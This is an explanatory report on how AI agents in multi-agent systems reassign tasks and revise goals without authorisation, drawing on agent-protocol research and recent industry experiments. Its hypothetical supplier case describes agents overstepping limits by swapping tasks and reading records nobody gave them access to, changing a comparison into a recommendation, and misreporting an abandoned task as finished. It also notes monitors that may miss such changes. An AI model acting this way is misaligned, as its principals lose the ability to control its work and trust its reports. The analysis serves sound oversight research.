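# Unauthorised Task Reassignment and Goal Revision in Multi-Agent AI Systems

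## Agents, tasks, goals and authority

Unauthorised task reassignment happens when AI agents that share a job change which of them does part of it without permission from anyone with the authority to give it. Unauthorised goal revision happens when agents change what the job is for without such permission. Both can arise in any multi-agent system, which is computer scientists' term for several agents that act in a shared environment or exchange messages. Neither requires malice or a malfunction. People in offices often swap duties and reinterpret briefs, usually for sensible reasons, and a manager who objects can normally find out what happened and put it right, but it is much less certain that someone overseeing AI agents could do the same.

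In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker buys packing material from five suppliers. Its purchasing manager asks an AI system for a report, due on Friday, that compares the five on price and punctuality. A committee will then read the report and choose. Three agents share the work. Two of them swap tasks on Wednesday, and on Thursday the third concludes that the report should recommend a supplier. On Friday the committee receives a comparison that ends with a recommendation it did not ask for.

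### What an agent is, and where its goal sits

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to achieve a specified goal. The agents that matter for the supplier report are built around a large language model. The model itself only produces text, but the software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions (a database query, an email, an edit to a file) and feeds the results back to the model as new text. In one common version of this loop, the model writes a plan, acts, observes the result and plans again. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so it can choose one that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed pipeline that calls a language model runs the same steps in the same order every time.

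When Reid and colleagues write that agents "plan", they mean that the model produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. They do not claim that the underlying process is the same. Words like "decides" and "agrees" should be read the same way when the subject is an agent.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older agent software, in which programmers explicitly specified beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from a mixture of training, prompts, memory and tools. What a language-model agent is trying to do at any moment depends on all four, so no single entry records its goal.

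**Instructions** include a standing description of the agent's role, which developers usually put in a "system prompt", and the particular request. For the agent that writes the supplier report, the role might be to write business documents, and the request might be to combine the figures into a comparison.

**Working context.** A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It holds the instructions, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own earlier output, all of which can influence the agent's next step. Reid and colleagues warn that as the window fills, agents may "forget" earlier instructions, lose track of the overall objective or deviate from their roles.

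**Memory files.** Anything that has to outlast the context window needs to go into a file or database that the agent can consult later. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that the software founder Clement Pang, speaking at an industry event, advised developers to give agents a specification outside the context window that the agents can read, search and edit as work progresses. This protects the goal from a crowded context, but it also lets an agent rewrite the goal.

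**Habits left by training.** Training adjusts a model's numerical weights, and the resulting habits are hard to inspect or revise. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact given to a language model in a prompt lasts only for that session, and that making it permanent requires costly retraining. Something similar presumably holds for aims. An instruction can override a tendency during a task without removing it. Developers do try to shape these tendencies. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, a statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them, but concedes in the preface that their behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In the supplier case, if most of the business reports in the training data closed with a recommendation, the writing agent could drift towards adding one without being instructed to.

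Finding out what an agent is currently aiming at therefore means searching several places, one of which is nearly unreadable. An intact original request is only weak evidence that the agent is still pursuing it.

### Two ways to arrange a group

In the more orderly arrangement, a central agent called the orchestrator splits a job into tasks and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. The subagents return their results to the orchestrator, which puts them together. Reid and colleagues note that the weakness of this design is that subagents generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator splits the job badly or describes a part of it carelessly, the subagents have little to check the description against.

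Peer agents have no authority over one another. They may share one goal and divide the work in conversation, which Reid and colleagues call a collaborative swarm. Or each may have its own ongoing task, as when a company's personnel, finance and IT departments each run an agent and the three must coordinate when a new employee joins. Each agent's goal then suits its department but may not suit the company as a whole.

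Real products mix the two. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers both subagents, which return their results to a main agent, and "agent teams". Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the members of a team share a task list and message each other directly. A lead agent can assign tasks, but a teammate that finishes one can also pick up the next free task without being assigned it. The feature is experimental and off by default. Once a user has turned it on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, with no request for confirmation, so a team can form without the user asking for one. Turning the feature on gives a kind of permission, but the change from a hierarchy to a group whose members communicate directly can still happen without anyone noticing it as a decision.

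The furniture maker's system is also a mixture. An orchestrator receives the manager's request and creates three subagents, one for prices, one for delivery records and one to write the report. Because the subagents can also message each other, the Wednesday swap can happen without an instruction from the orchestrator.

### Who the work is for

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the example, it is the furniture maker, speaking through its purchasing manager. Many agents have more than one principal. Anthropic's constitution, for example, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models, and the end users of those products. The orchestrator gives the subagents their orders, but it only passes on what the firm gave it, so it is not a principal.

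A mandate is the goal, limits and powers that a principal has granted to an agent, including any power to reassign tasks or revise goals. Mandates are seldom complete. The firm's purchasing manager stated a goal (compare five suppliers), implied a limit (the committee chooses) and, by using a system with an orchestrator, accepted that the orchestrator would divide the job. The manager did not say whether the subagents could trade tasks among themselves, probably because the question never came up.

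Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a party working on another's behalf has its own motives and may withhold information or distort the task to suit them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this only partly fits present-day AI. They write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite controlled experiments in which models concealed their aims. Problems more often come from a badly specified objective. The supplier case fits this explanation, since the writing agent has nothing to gain from any of the five firms.

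### Four things that can move

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegating a job involves both dividing it into pieces and assigning authority and responsibility, which makes accountability for the outcome part of delegation. Their definition also requires clarity of intent. It helps to distinguish four things when following a task from one agent to another.

The *work* is the activity, such as looking up prices or drafting paragraphs. The *permissions* are the access and powers it needs, such as the right to open the purchase ledger. *Responsibility* is the duty to deliver the result and answer for it, and the agent that holds this duty has task ownership. An agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, so answering for the result means only that the orchestrator returns to that agent when something is missing, and a person tracing a mistake starts there. Legal liability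 stays with people and firms. The *goal* is what the work is meant to bring about.

When a competent manager delegates to a competent employee, all four usually pass to the employee together, which is why everyday language has one word for the transfer. Between AI agents, some can easily pass without the others.

| Step | Work | Permissions | Responsibility | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator assigns the three parts | Moves to the subagents | Move in part: each subagent gets access to the records for its own task | Splits: each subagent answers for its part, the orchestrator for the whole | Stays: a comparison of five suppliers |
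| The price agent and the delivery agent swap tasks | Moves, in both directions | Stay where they were | In doubt: the two agents act as if it had moved, the orchestrator's task list has the old owners | Stays |
| The writing agent adds a recommendation | Stays | Stay | Stays | Moves: from comparing suppliers to picking one |

The swap may have been a good idea if, for example, the delivery records were enormous spreadsheets and the price agent had the better tool for them. But the agents' permissions did not change with their tasks. The agent now collecting prices cannot open the purchase ledger, so it either stalls or asks the other agent, which still has access, to fetch the figures. Asking gets the report finished, but it also means that an agent is working with financial records to which nobody gave it access. Giving every agent access to everything at the start would avoid this problem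 but remove any protection that separate permissions offered. The swap also makes responsibility harder to trace. If one of the prices proves wrong, the task list will lead an investigator to the wrong agent, because it still shows the original assignments.

Thursday's change is harder to spot. A supervisor who compared the task list, the access rights and the name on each file before and after would find them identical, because only the document's purpose changed. The new purpose can also spread. Having settled on a favourite supplier, the writing agent asks the other two agents for evidence of its reliability, such as favourable delivery statistics. The request triggers no safety filter, and they send the evidence. Their tasks have now changed too, from measuring all five firms to supporting one. Tomašev and colleagues describe this weakness using a term from the study of organisations,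 the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think about them. They argue that for current AI systems this zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter, and that it lets small mismatches of intent pass from one agent to the next along a chain.

The recommendation may still have been excellent advice, and the committee may even be glad of it. But an agent's authority to make a change depends on whether the power to make it traces back to the principal, not on whether the change is an improvement.

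### Why the question has become practical

When an agent ran for a few minutes while the person who started it watched, an unintended change of plan was easy to see and undo. Firms now leave groups of agents alone for much longer. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* quotes an executive at the marketing agency who said that some runs last 36 to 48 hours, with several agents splitting the work and reviewing each other's output. Until a few months earlier, developers had to write detailed instructions for how the agents should divide tasks and pass work along, but he said current models "spin up their own agentic setup." This is one company's account of its own success, and its staff still write the requirements before a run begins, but the agents now work out how to divide the tasks.

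OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach objectives together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, which is based on interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's figures for oversight. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the record afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, fewer than one for every four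 million agent decisions. Anthropic built the monitors to catch threats, including ones that develop gradually across several agents, and they may well do that, but they could miss two agents that politely trade assignments, because this would not look much like a threat.

One person can follow only so many agents. Management researchers call the equivalent limit for human staff the span of control, and Tomašev and colleagues stress that it varies with the domain and the stakes. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, an opinion piece that calls for a ban on large swarms, puts the limit at perhaps ten agents, above which no person or group could keep track of everything. Anthropic's August total was about three thousand times that number. Davenport offers no measurement to support his limit, and it may be too low for routine work.

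## How agents divide work and change who owns a task

When a group of agents is too large for a person to supervise task by task, the agents need a procedure for assigning tasks and for reassigning them when something goes wrong. Computer scientists worked on both problems decades before language models could do office work. Their designs mostly treat a change of owner as a routine event that the agents handle themselves. Developers of current systems have recreated many of these procedures, often with fewer explicit rules.

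### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers can divide work when none has enough information to solve the whole problem and none controls the others. A machine with a task to hand out, called the manager, has to find a suitable idle machine, while idle machines have to find suitable work. The manager monitors progress and uses the result, and the machine that carries out the task is called the contractor. These roles last for one task only, so a machine can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

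Smith demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network that tracked vehicle traffic over a large area. Some machines had sensors but little processing power, and others could process signals but had no sensors. In his example, processing machine 25 needed signals from its area.

1. Machine 25 broadcasts an announcement. It describes the task briefly, requires bidders to have a sensor and to be in the right area, lists what a bid should contain and sets a deadline.
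2. Machines with sensors rank the announcements they receive. Each prefers the nearest manager, because distance makes communication harder, so it waits until just before that manager's deadline and then bids. Machine 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
3. Machine 25 ranks the bids. It wants several types of sensor with good coverage of its area, so it may choose more than one bidder. Its award to machine 42 names the two sensors it wants. A manager that receives a good enough bid early can make the award without waiting for the deadline.
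4. Machine 42 does the work and sends a report, either at the end or in instalments.

Smith describes the process as a negotiation because both sides choose. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of its own subcontractors.

Tasks can change owner after that. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another machine. A manager can also send a termination message, which ends the contract and every subcontract beneath it. If an announcement attracts no bids, the manager can ask the other machines whether they are busy, ineligible or giving priority to other tasks. If they are all ineligible, the manager may loosen its requirements.

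Loosening a requirement did no harm in a simulated traffic network, but it would matter more in the furniture maker's supplier report. Suppose the orchestrator searched for an agent with clearance to read the purchase ledger, found none available and dropped the clearance requirement. Assigning the task this way would remove a safeguard that the firm might have valued more than meeting the deadline.

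Contractors have less freedom than managers, because a bid is binding and a machine that wins several tasks has to queue them. Smith also decided against the central register of contracts that an earlier system had kept, because leaving it out reduced the number of messages. Only the manager and the contractor need to have information about who owns a task, which makes it harder for a person to find out later which agent was responsible for what.

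A standards body for agent software later adopted the Contract Net protocol, and researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent split its job into parts, estimate the cost of doing each part itself, and compare that with the price of an outside agent, allowing for delay, data transfer and the risk of relying on an unfamiliar agent. The paper also points out that Contract Net generates heavy message traffic in large systems and handles failed tasks crudely. Bidding is harder still with language-model agents, because their skills are difficult to describe precisely and the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

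In a test on 240 real tasks, outsourcing cut costs by 20.3% when the agent sometimes chose at random instead of following its own estimates, but by only 1.9% without the random choices. An investigator might therefore find that a particular agent received a particular task only by chance. The contractor may also belong to another company. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in April 2025, lets agents advertise their skills to each other in a standard file, regardless of who built them.

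### Commitments and the rules for dropping them

Contract Net lets managers cancel contracts, but it offers little guidance on when an agent should reconsider what it has taken on. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) argued that every method of coordinating agents can be reduced to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to follow a course of action, and it ties up the resources that the action needs. A convention is a rule that specifies when an agent should reconsider its commitments and what it should do in those circumstances.

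Commitments are useful because other agents can plan around them. If the writing agent knows that the delivery figures will arrive on Thursday, it can draft everything else first. But circumstances change. An agent that never reconsidered its commitments would sometimes finish work that had become pointless, while one that reconsidered constantly would finish very little. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than more cautious ones at every rate of change tested. However, he adds that sophisticated conventions become much more useful where conditions are uncertain and change quickly.

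He gives a sample convention for agents with limited capacity to communicate. An agent drops a commitment when it has achieved the goal, the goal has become unattainable, or the reason for pursuing it has disappeared. If it succeeded, it informs every agent with a related commitment. If it gave up, it must inform the agents that cannot proceed without its result. It also informs agents that would have found the result useful, but only if the communication channels have room.

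Agents that make a joint commitment have stricter duties. Each must tell the rest of the team when its commitment changes, and the others must then check whether the joint effort can still work. A more elaborate version, which builds on theories of joint intention, also specifies what the agents do when a plan fails. They first look for a new plan with the same team, then for one with a different team, and abandon the shared objective only if they can find neither.

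Even the minimum version would have helped in the supplier case. The two agents that swapped tasks on Wednesday would have had to tell the rest of the team, including the orchestrator, and the task list could then have shown the correct owners. The furniture maker would still not have been told, because the notices in Jennings's sample conventions go only to other agents. He was writing about how to keep a team coherent rather than who should answer to whom, but a designer could easily add a person to the recipients.

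Designers may also let the agents choose the convention. In Jennings's account, a system designer can impose one convention on the whole community, two agents can negotiate their own, or one agent can force its preference on the other if it has the authority. In the last two cases, the agents would decide the terms on which they may drop tasks, as well as whether to drop a particular one.

### Paying to withdraw

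Telling others about a change may be enough when all the agents work for the same organisation, but agents with different owners have less reason to tolerate the inconvenience. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) note in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that Smith's managers could cancel half-finished work without compensation only because the contractors did not mind losing the effort.

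Designers of systems for self-interested agents had usually made contracts fully binding. A contract could instead set out what happens in every foreseeable situation, but the list of situations quickly becomes unmanageable, and an agent that is the only one able to observe an event may have an incentive to lie about it. Sandholm and Lesser propose a simpler "leveled commitment" contract, which either party can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty specified in the contract. The parties choose their level of commitment by setting the penalty anywhere from zero, which makes the contract meaningless, to an amount high enough to make it binding in practice.

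For example, suppose a manager agent agrees to pay a contractor agent 10 for a task that costs the contractor 6, so the contractor would net 4. Another job then appears that would net the contractor 9, but the contractor cannot do both. Withdrawing from the first contract means paying the manager 3, which would leave the contractor with 6 instead of 4, so it withdraws. The manager pays a replacement 12 and keeps the 3, so the task costs it 9 instead of 10. Both agents gain without consulting a human.

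The contractor would have left if the penalty were below 5, and the manager would have been better off if it were above 2. But whether both benefit also depends on what the replacement charges.

| Outcome in the illustration | Contractor's net gain | Manager's net cost |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor stays | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 |
| It withdraws, and the replacement charges 12 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
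| It withdraws, and the replacement charges 16 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 16 − 3 = 13 |

If the replacement charges 16, the manager loses 3 and the contractor gains 2. The contractor would still withdraw, because it does not consider the replacement's price. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that the other party can lose more from a withdrawal than the withdrawing agent gains.

A more calculating agent might not withdraw even when it would prefer to leave. If the manager leaves first, the contractor can take the rival job and also collects a penalty. Suppose that the manager would also owe 3 for leaving, and that the rival job will still be available. Withdrawing now gives the contractor a certain 6. Waiting gives it 12 if the manager leaves and 4 if the manager stays. If *p* is the probability that the manager leaves, waiting is better on average when 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6, or *p* > 1/4. If both agents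 reason like this, they may stay in a contract that each would prefer to leave.

Despite this problem, Sandholm and Lesser prove that both parties can expect to do better under a suitable leveled-commitment contract than under any binding one, if there is some chance of a sufficiently attractive outside offer. Such contracts also allow some deals that neither agent would risk if it could not back out.

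The proof concerns the payoffs of the two agents that sign the contract. For simplicity, the model assumes all the offers are for the same work and differ only in price. That leaves out much of what a principal might care about, such as how careful the replacement is, which company runs it and whether it should be reading confidential accounts. In the illustration, the manager agent saves 1, but the model does not address whether the firm behind it would accept a different contractor in return for that saving.

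One agent's withdrawal from a contract may also make it worthwhile for another to leave a different one, and agents can fall into loops in which they repeatedly leave and rejoin the same contract. They can get around a ban on signing again by writing a new contract with identical terms. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time, so that tasks move fairly freely at first and then settle. The penalties must depend at least partly on absolute time, because the loops can continue if the clock restarts with each contract. In later work, Lesser (2011) and a colleague let the agents negotiate the penalty along with the price, which would allow them to decide how easily their tasks can be reassigned.

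### The adaptive coordination cycle

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a framework that combines several of these ideas for present-day agents. They argue that a fixed plan is inadequate for a long or uncertain task, and that a delegator (the agent or person that handed over the work) should be able to switch to another agent partway through. They call this adaptive coordination.

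It begins with a trigger, which can be external or internal to the agent doing the work. Externally, the delegator may change the specification or cancel the task, an outside resource may fail or become more expensive, a more urgent task may arrive, or a security system may flag something suspicious. Internally, the agent may work too slowly, exceed its budget, produce an intermediate result that fails a check, or stop responding. Tomašev and colleagues expect budget overruns to be frequent because costs are hard to estimate in complex environments.

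Once monitoring detects a trigger, the delegator diagnoses the cause and decides how quickly to respond. It can adjust the agent's settings, give a subtask to someone else, or divide the whole job again and allocate the new pieces. It can also pass the problem up to the original delegator or a human overseer.

Whether a delegator reassigns a task or escalates it depends mainly on whether the failure can be undone. If it can, the delegator may reassign the subtask automatically. If it cannot and the task is critical, the delegator must stop the work immediately or involve a human. For example, drafting an email is reversible, but sending it outside the company is not.

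This is a sensible way to ration human attention, but it leaves gaps. The rule does not cover tasks that are irreversible but fairly unimportant, such as a routine email to a supplier. It also depends on the delegator classifying the task correctly. Everything in the supplier report is reversible until the committee reads it, so an orchestrator following the rule could reassign all three subagents' tasks several times without telling the purchasing manager. The manager might not mind, unless a reassignment gave an agent access to records it should not have seen.

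Tomašev and colleagues consider two ways of running the cycle. A central delegator can see all the tasks and agents, but the system depends on it and it can become a bottleneck. Alternatively, agents can bid for reassigned tasks in an auction, and an agent that abandons its task may have to pay the difference if the replacement costs more. In the illustration above, if the replacement charged 12, the contractor would owe 2 and the manager would pay 10 as planned. If the replacement charged 16, the contractor would owe 6. The rival job would then leave it with only 3, so it would keep its original task.

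Making an agent that withdraws cover the difference therefore removes the incentive for the most harmful withdrawals, but the agent has to decide before it knows how much it will owe. Sandholm and Lesser make this criticism of a similar rule in a US government auction of radio frequencies, where bidders who retracted an offer had to cover any shortfall when the item was sold again.

The parties can also name a backup agent in the original agreement. If the first agent misses a deadline for proving its progress, the task and the payment pass automatically to the backup. No agent has to decide on the transfer at that point, because the parties agreed to it when they signed.

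Frequent reassignment also causes problems. Two barely qualified agents could pass a task back and forth, or one failure could set off a cascade of reassignments that wastes resources. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a waiting period before agents can bid again, smaller changes to an agent's reputation after each result, and fees that rise when a task is reassigned often. These measures would also slow urgent reassignments, and their strength would have to be set by experiment. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework.

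An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why some kind of brake is necessary. Agents had to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they set up background programs that tried to get their jobs accepted 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

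### Orchestrators and shared task lists

Most current systems are less formal than any of these schemes. An orchestrator may reassign tasks, agents may take them from a shared list (as in Claude Code's agent teams), or agents may work out who does what on a forum while editing the same files.

Aime is a well-documented example that uses an orchestrator and a shared list. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*AIME*, 2025) built it at the Chinese technology company ByteDance to replace "plan-and-execute", in which a planning agent writes a complete plan, assigns the tasks to agents with fixed roles and waits for them to finish. The plan cannot adapt when a task turns out differently than expected. The agents may also lack the right skills, and important information often gets lost when one agent hands over to another.

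In Aime, a planner receives the user's request and breaks it into a list of subtasks, each with criteria for completion. It sends the next subtask to a component called the actor factory, which builds an agent for that job. The factory gives the agent a professional role, tools, relevant background knowledge, details of its environment and a format for its answer. The agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and reports its progress to a central record that the planner and all other agents can consult. When the agent finishes, the planner evaluates the result, revises the list and sends out the next subtask.

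Shi and colleagues write the planner's part of the cycle as a function. In simplified form, it is:

(L<sub>t+1</sub>, g<sub>t+1</sub>) = Planner(G, L<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>)

The planner uses the overall goal, G, the current task list, L<sub>t</sub>, and the history of results so far, H<sub>t</sub>, to produce a new list, L<sub>t+1</sub>, and the next action, g<sub>t+1</sub>. If a subtask fails, the planner can add an alternative to the list and start on it in the same step. G appears only as an input, so the design gives the planner no way to replace the user's goal outright. But the planner can rewrite every subtask that serves the goal, and it judges whether the results are satisfactory.

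For example, Aime might be producing the supplier report when two suppliers send their delivery records as scanned images. The agent working on delivery times cannot read them and reports a failure. The planner adds a subtask to transcribe the scans, and the factory builds a new agent with text-recognition software. Part of the delivery work now has a different owner, which the system created for that task, whereas a Contract Net manager has to choose from the available machines.

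The central record makes this change much easier to trace than Wednesday's swap. Anyone who reads it should be able to see that a second agent took over the scans and why the planner created that agent. But the agents write the progress reports themselves, so any mistake in a report would carry over into the record. The workflow also has no step where the planner checks back with the user between the initial request and the finished result. A developer could add one, but most users would probably find it a nuisance for a task like the scans.

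Shi and colleagues report that Aime outperformed specialised systems on tests of general reasoning, programming and web browsing. This is evidence that flexible reassignment helps agents finish tasks. The tests measured whether the agents succeeded, so we can learn little from them about whether users would have approved of the reassignments.

### Leaving the agents to organise themselves

Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, giving a clear instruction and getting a result back, as an orchestrator does with its subagents. Agents have more difficulty working with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank.

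Agents can still divide up work when the pieces are fairly independent. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The agents developed specialities without being assigned them, concentrating on particular types of flaw and building their own tools.

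With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents working independently, which Anthropic had directed to core parts of the software, found 21 in 6.5 million tokens. Much of the difference arose because about half of the group's discoveries lay outside those parts. Within them, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so self-organisation changed which work got done more clearly than it improved the work.

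Building a large program is harder to divide, because one agent's changes can break another's. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents again had their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and also a repository for the game's code. Anthropic tested five models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and gave the groups three kinds of instruction. The first was simply to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and required the others to take assignments from it.

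The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

The models differed much more in how they shared the work. Anthropic measured this in two ways. The first was the proportion of pull requests that the agents merged. A pull request is a proposal to change the main version of a program, and merging it means accepting the changes. Larger groups merged a smaller share, and the decline was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents using these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

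The other measure, code sharing, is how much an agent works on files that other agents have also written. For each file an agent has worked on, Anthropic takes the proportion written by other agents, then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score near zero means the agent keeps almost entirely to its own files.

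Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their pull requests, largely because the typical agent kept to its own files, so few changes conflicted. This also avoided disputes over ownership, but it works only until someone needs a change that spans several agents' files, or until an agent stops working and leaves behind files that no other agent knows well. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and sharing was low in absolute terms for every model. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily produce a more collaborative group.

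Naming a chief executive is roughly what a human manager would do to establish who may assign work, yet the instructions had only a weak effect. It would be risky to conclude that hierarchy makes no difference to agents, because all the games were poor, so their quality reveals little about differences between the groups. Anthropic also averaged its figures for merging and code sharing across the three kinds of instruction, and those averages don't show whether agents with a chief executive merged more of their work, or whether they followed its assignments at all. The agents in each group were trying to build the same game, whereas those in Anthropic's code-migration experiment had incompatible instructions and fought over the result.

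Self-organising agents also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents using the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate working copy of the code named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a program for rendering realistic images or a compiler (a program that translates code) able to compile itself. Although the agents could discuss their plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

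This is a problem for any system in which agents choose their own tasks, including one based on bidding. Smith's machines had different sensors in different places, so a manager had good reason to prefer one bid to another. Agents that share a model and have seen similar information are likely to bid for the same tasks and describe their abilities similarly. A manager would then learn little from the bids about which agent should do the work, unless the developers had given the agents different tools, information or roles beforehand.

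## How an agent's goal changes while it works

Besides being reassigned to another agent, a task can itself change while an agent is working on it, sometimes so gradually that no single step looks like a decision to change it.

### Four grades of change

An agent can add a subgoal, reinterpret its instruction, adopt a different objective or abandon the task. An agent working on the supplier report could do any of these.

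| Grade | Example | Goal revision? |
|---|---|---|
| New subgoal | The delivery agent decides to put all the delivery dates into one format before it counts late orders | No |
| New reading of the instruction | Halfway through, it starts to count an order as punctual if it arrived within a week of the promised date | Yes |
| Different objective | The writing agent sets out to recommend a supplier | Yes |
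| Abandonment | The price agent stops looking for one supplier's prices and marks its task as finished | Yes |

A subgoal is a step towards the goal. The delivery agent converts the dates only to help it count late orders, and it should skip the conversion if the dates already match. Adding a subgoal is ordinary planning because the agent's goal stays the same.

When an agent reinterprets the manager's instruction, the words stay the same but the test of success changes. A supplier that always delivers three days late would have no punctual orders on the strict reading and a perfect record on the looser one. The manager never defined punctuality, so the agent had to choose a reading at the start. That first choice didn't revise the goal, but switching to another reading later does. Limits can change in the same way. If the writing agent loses track of the committee's role in making the choice,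 it no longer sees that making the choice in its report is a mistake.

An agent that abandons its task causes little trouble if it reports doing so. But the price agent in the table marks its task as finished, so the orchestrator has no reason to look for another agent to do it.

The grades describe how far the goal has moved, and a principal may have allowed a change of any grade. The purchasing manager, for example, might be happy for the agent to work out what punctuality means.

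### When a committed agent may give up

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment to a goal. An agent has a persistent goal, *p*, if it believes *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. If the goal rests on a reason, *q*, the agent can also drop *p* if it comes to believe that *q* no longer holds. Jennings's sample convention lets an agent drop a commitment under the same three conditions.

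All three depend on what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished may stop, and under the theory this would not be a lapse in commitment. The choice of *q* matters too. If the delivery agent is counting late orders because the purchasing manager wants the figures, it should carry on until it believes the manager no longer wants them. If its reason is that the figures will be useful, it can stop as soon as it concludes they won't be. Cohen and Levesque's definition allows either reason, so a designer could tie an agent's commitment to its principal's wishes or to its own judgement.

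*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three strategies for deciding when to drop an intention. Suppose an agent is collecting delivery figures for a manager when one supplier closes and its records disappear. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps looking until it believes it has the figures. A *single-minded* agent also stops if it believes it cannot get them. An *open-minded* agent keeps looking only while getting the figures remains one of its goals. This lets it respond when plans change, but the manager can rely on it only as far as they can rely on whatever determines its goals.

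Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) extended the theory to teams in *On Acting Together*. If a member of a team with a joint persistent goal privately concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, it must try to make sure the whole team knows before it stops. Jennings's rules for joint commitments are similar.

Here too, each agent owes this duty to the team and not to the principal. If the price agent decides that the comparison is pointless and convinces the other two, all three can stop work having met every obligation to one another, even though the purchasing manager doesn't find out until Friday.

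These theories describe agents that give up a goal because of something they believe. A language-model agent can also lose part of its goal without forming any belief about it, because it never received the relevant text or the text is no longer in its context.

### Limits that get lost when a job is split

When an orchestrator splits a job among subagents, a requirement about one part, such as which years of delivery records to use, naturally goes into that subagent's task description, but a requirement about the whole job has no obvious place. For example, the orchestrator might tell the writing agent to "write up the findings for Friday's decision" without saying who will decide. The writing agent could then recommend a supplier and still have followed its instructions.

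A shared budget can go wrong in the same way. If the manager allows the system to spend 300 on market data and the orchestrator gives that figure to all three subagents, each could spend 250 and appear to be within the limit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of how intent is lost along a chain of agents. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after *k* handovers is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. If ε is 3%, a chain of five agents loses about 14% of the original intent and a chain of ten about 26%. These figures illustrate the formula and do not come from measurements. The model assumes that every handover is equally risky and that lost intent is never recovered, but a writing agent could recover some by asking the orchestrator who will choose the supplier.

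Keeping a whole job with one agent avoids handovers but fills its context window. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat this as a trade-off in which splitting a job is worthwhile once the harm from a long context exceeds the harm from passing information between agents. When agents reconciled a financial ledger, their model predicted the divided system's success rate to within 9 percentage points. They measured whether the agents got the figures right, not whether the agents respected limits on what to do with them.

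### Drift over a long run

An agent may deviate from its instructions even when it has them in full. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) as managers of a simulated share portfolio.

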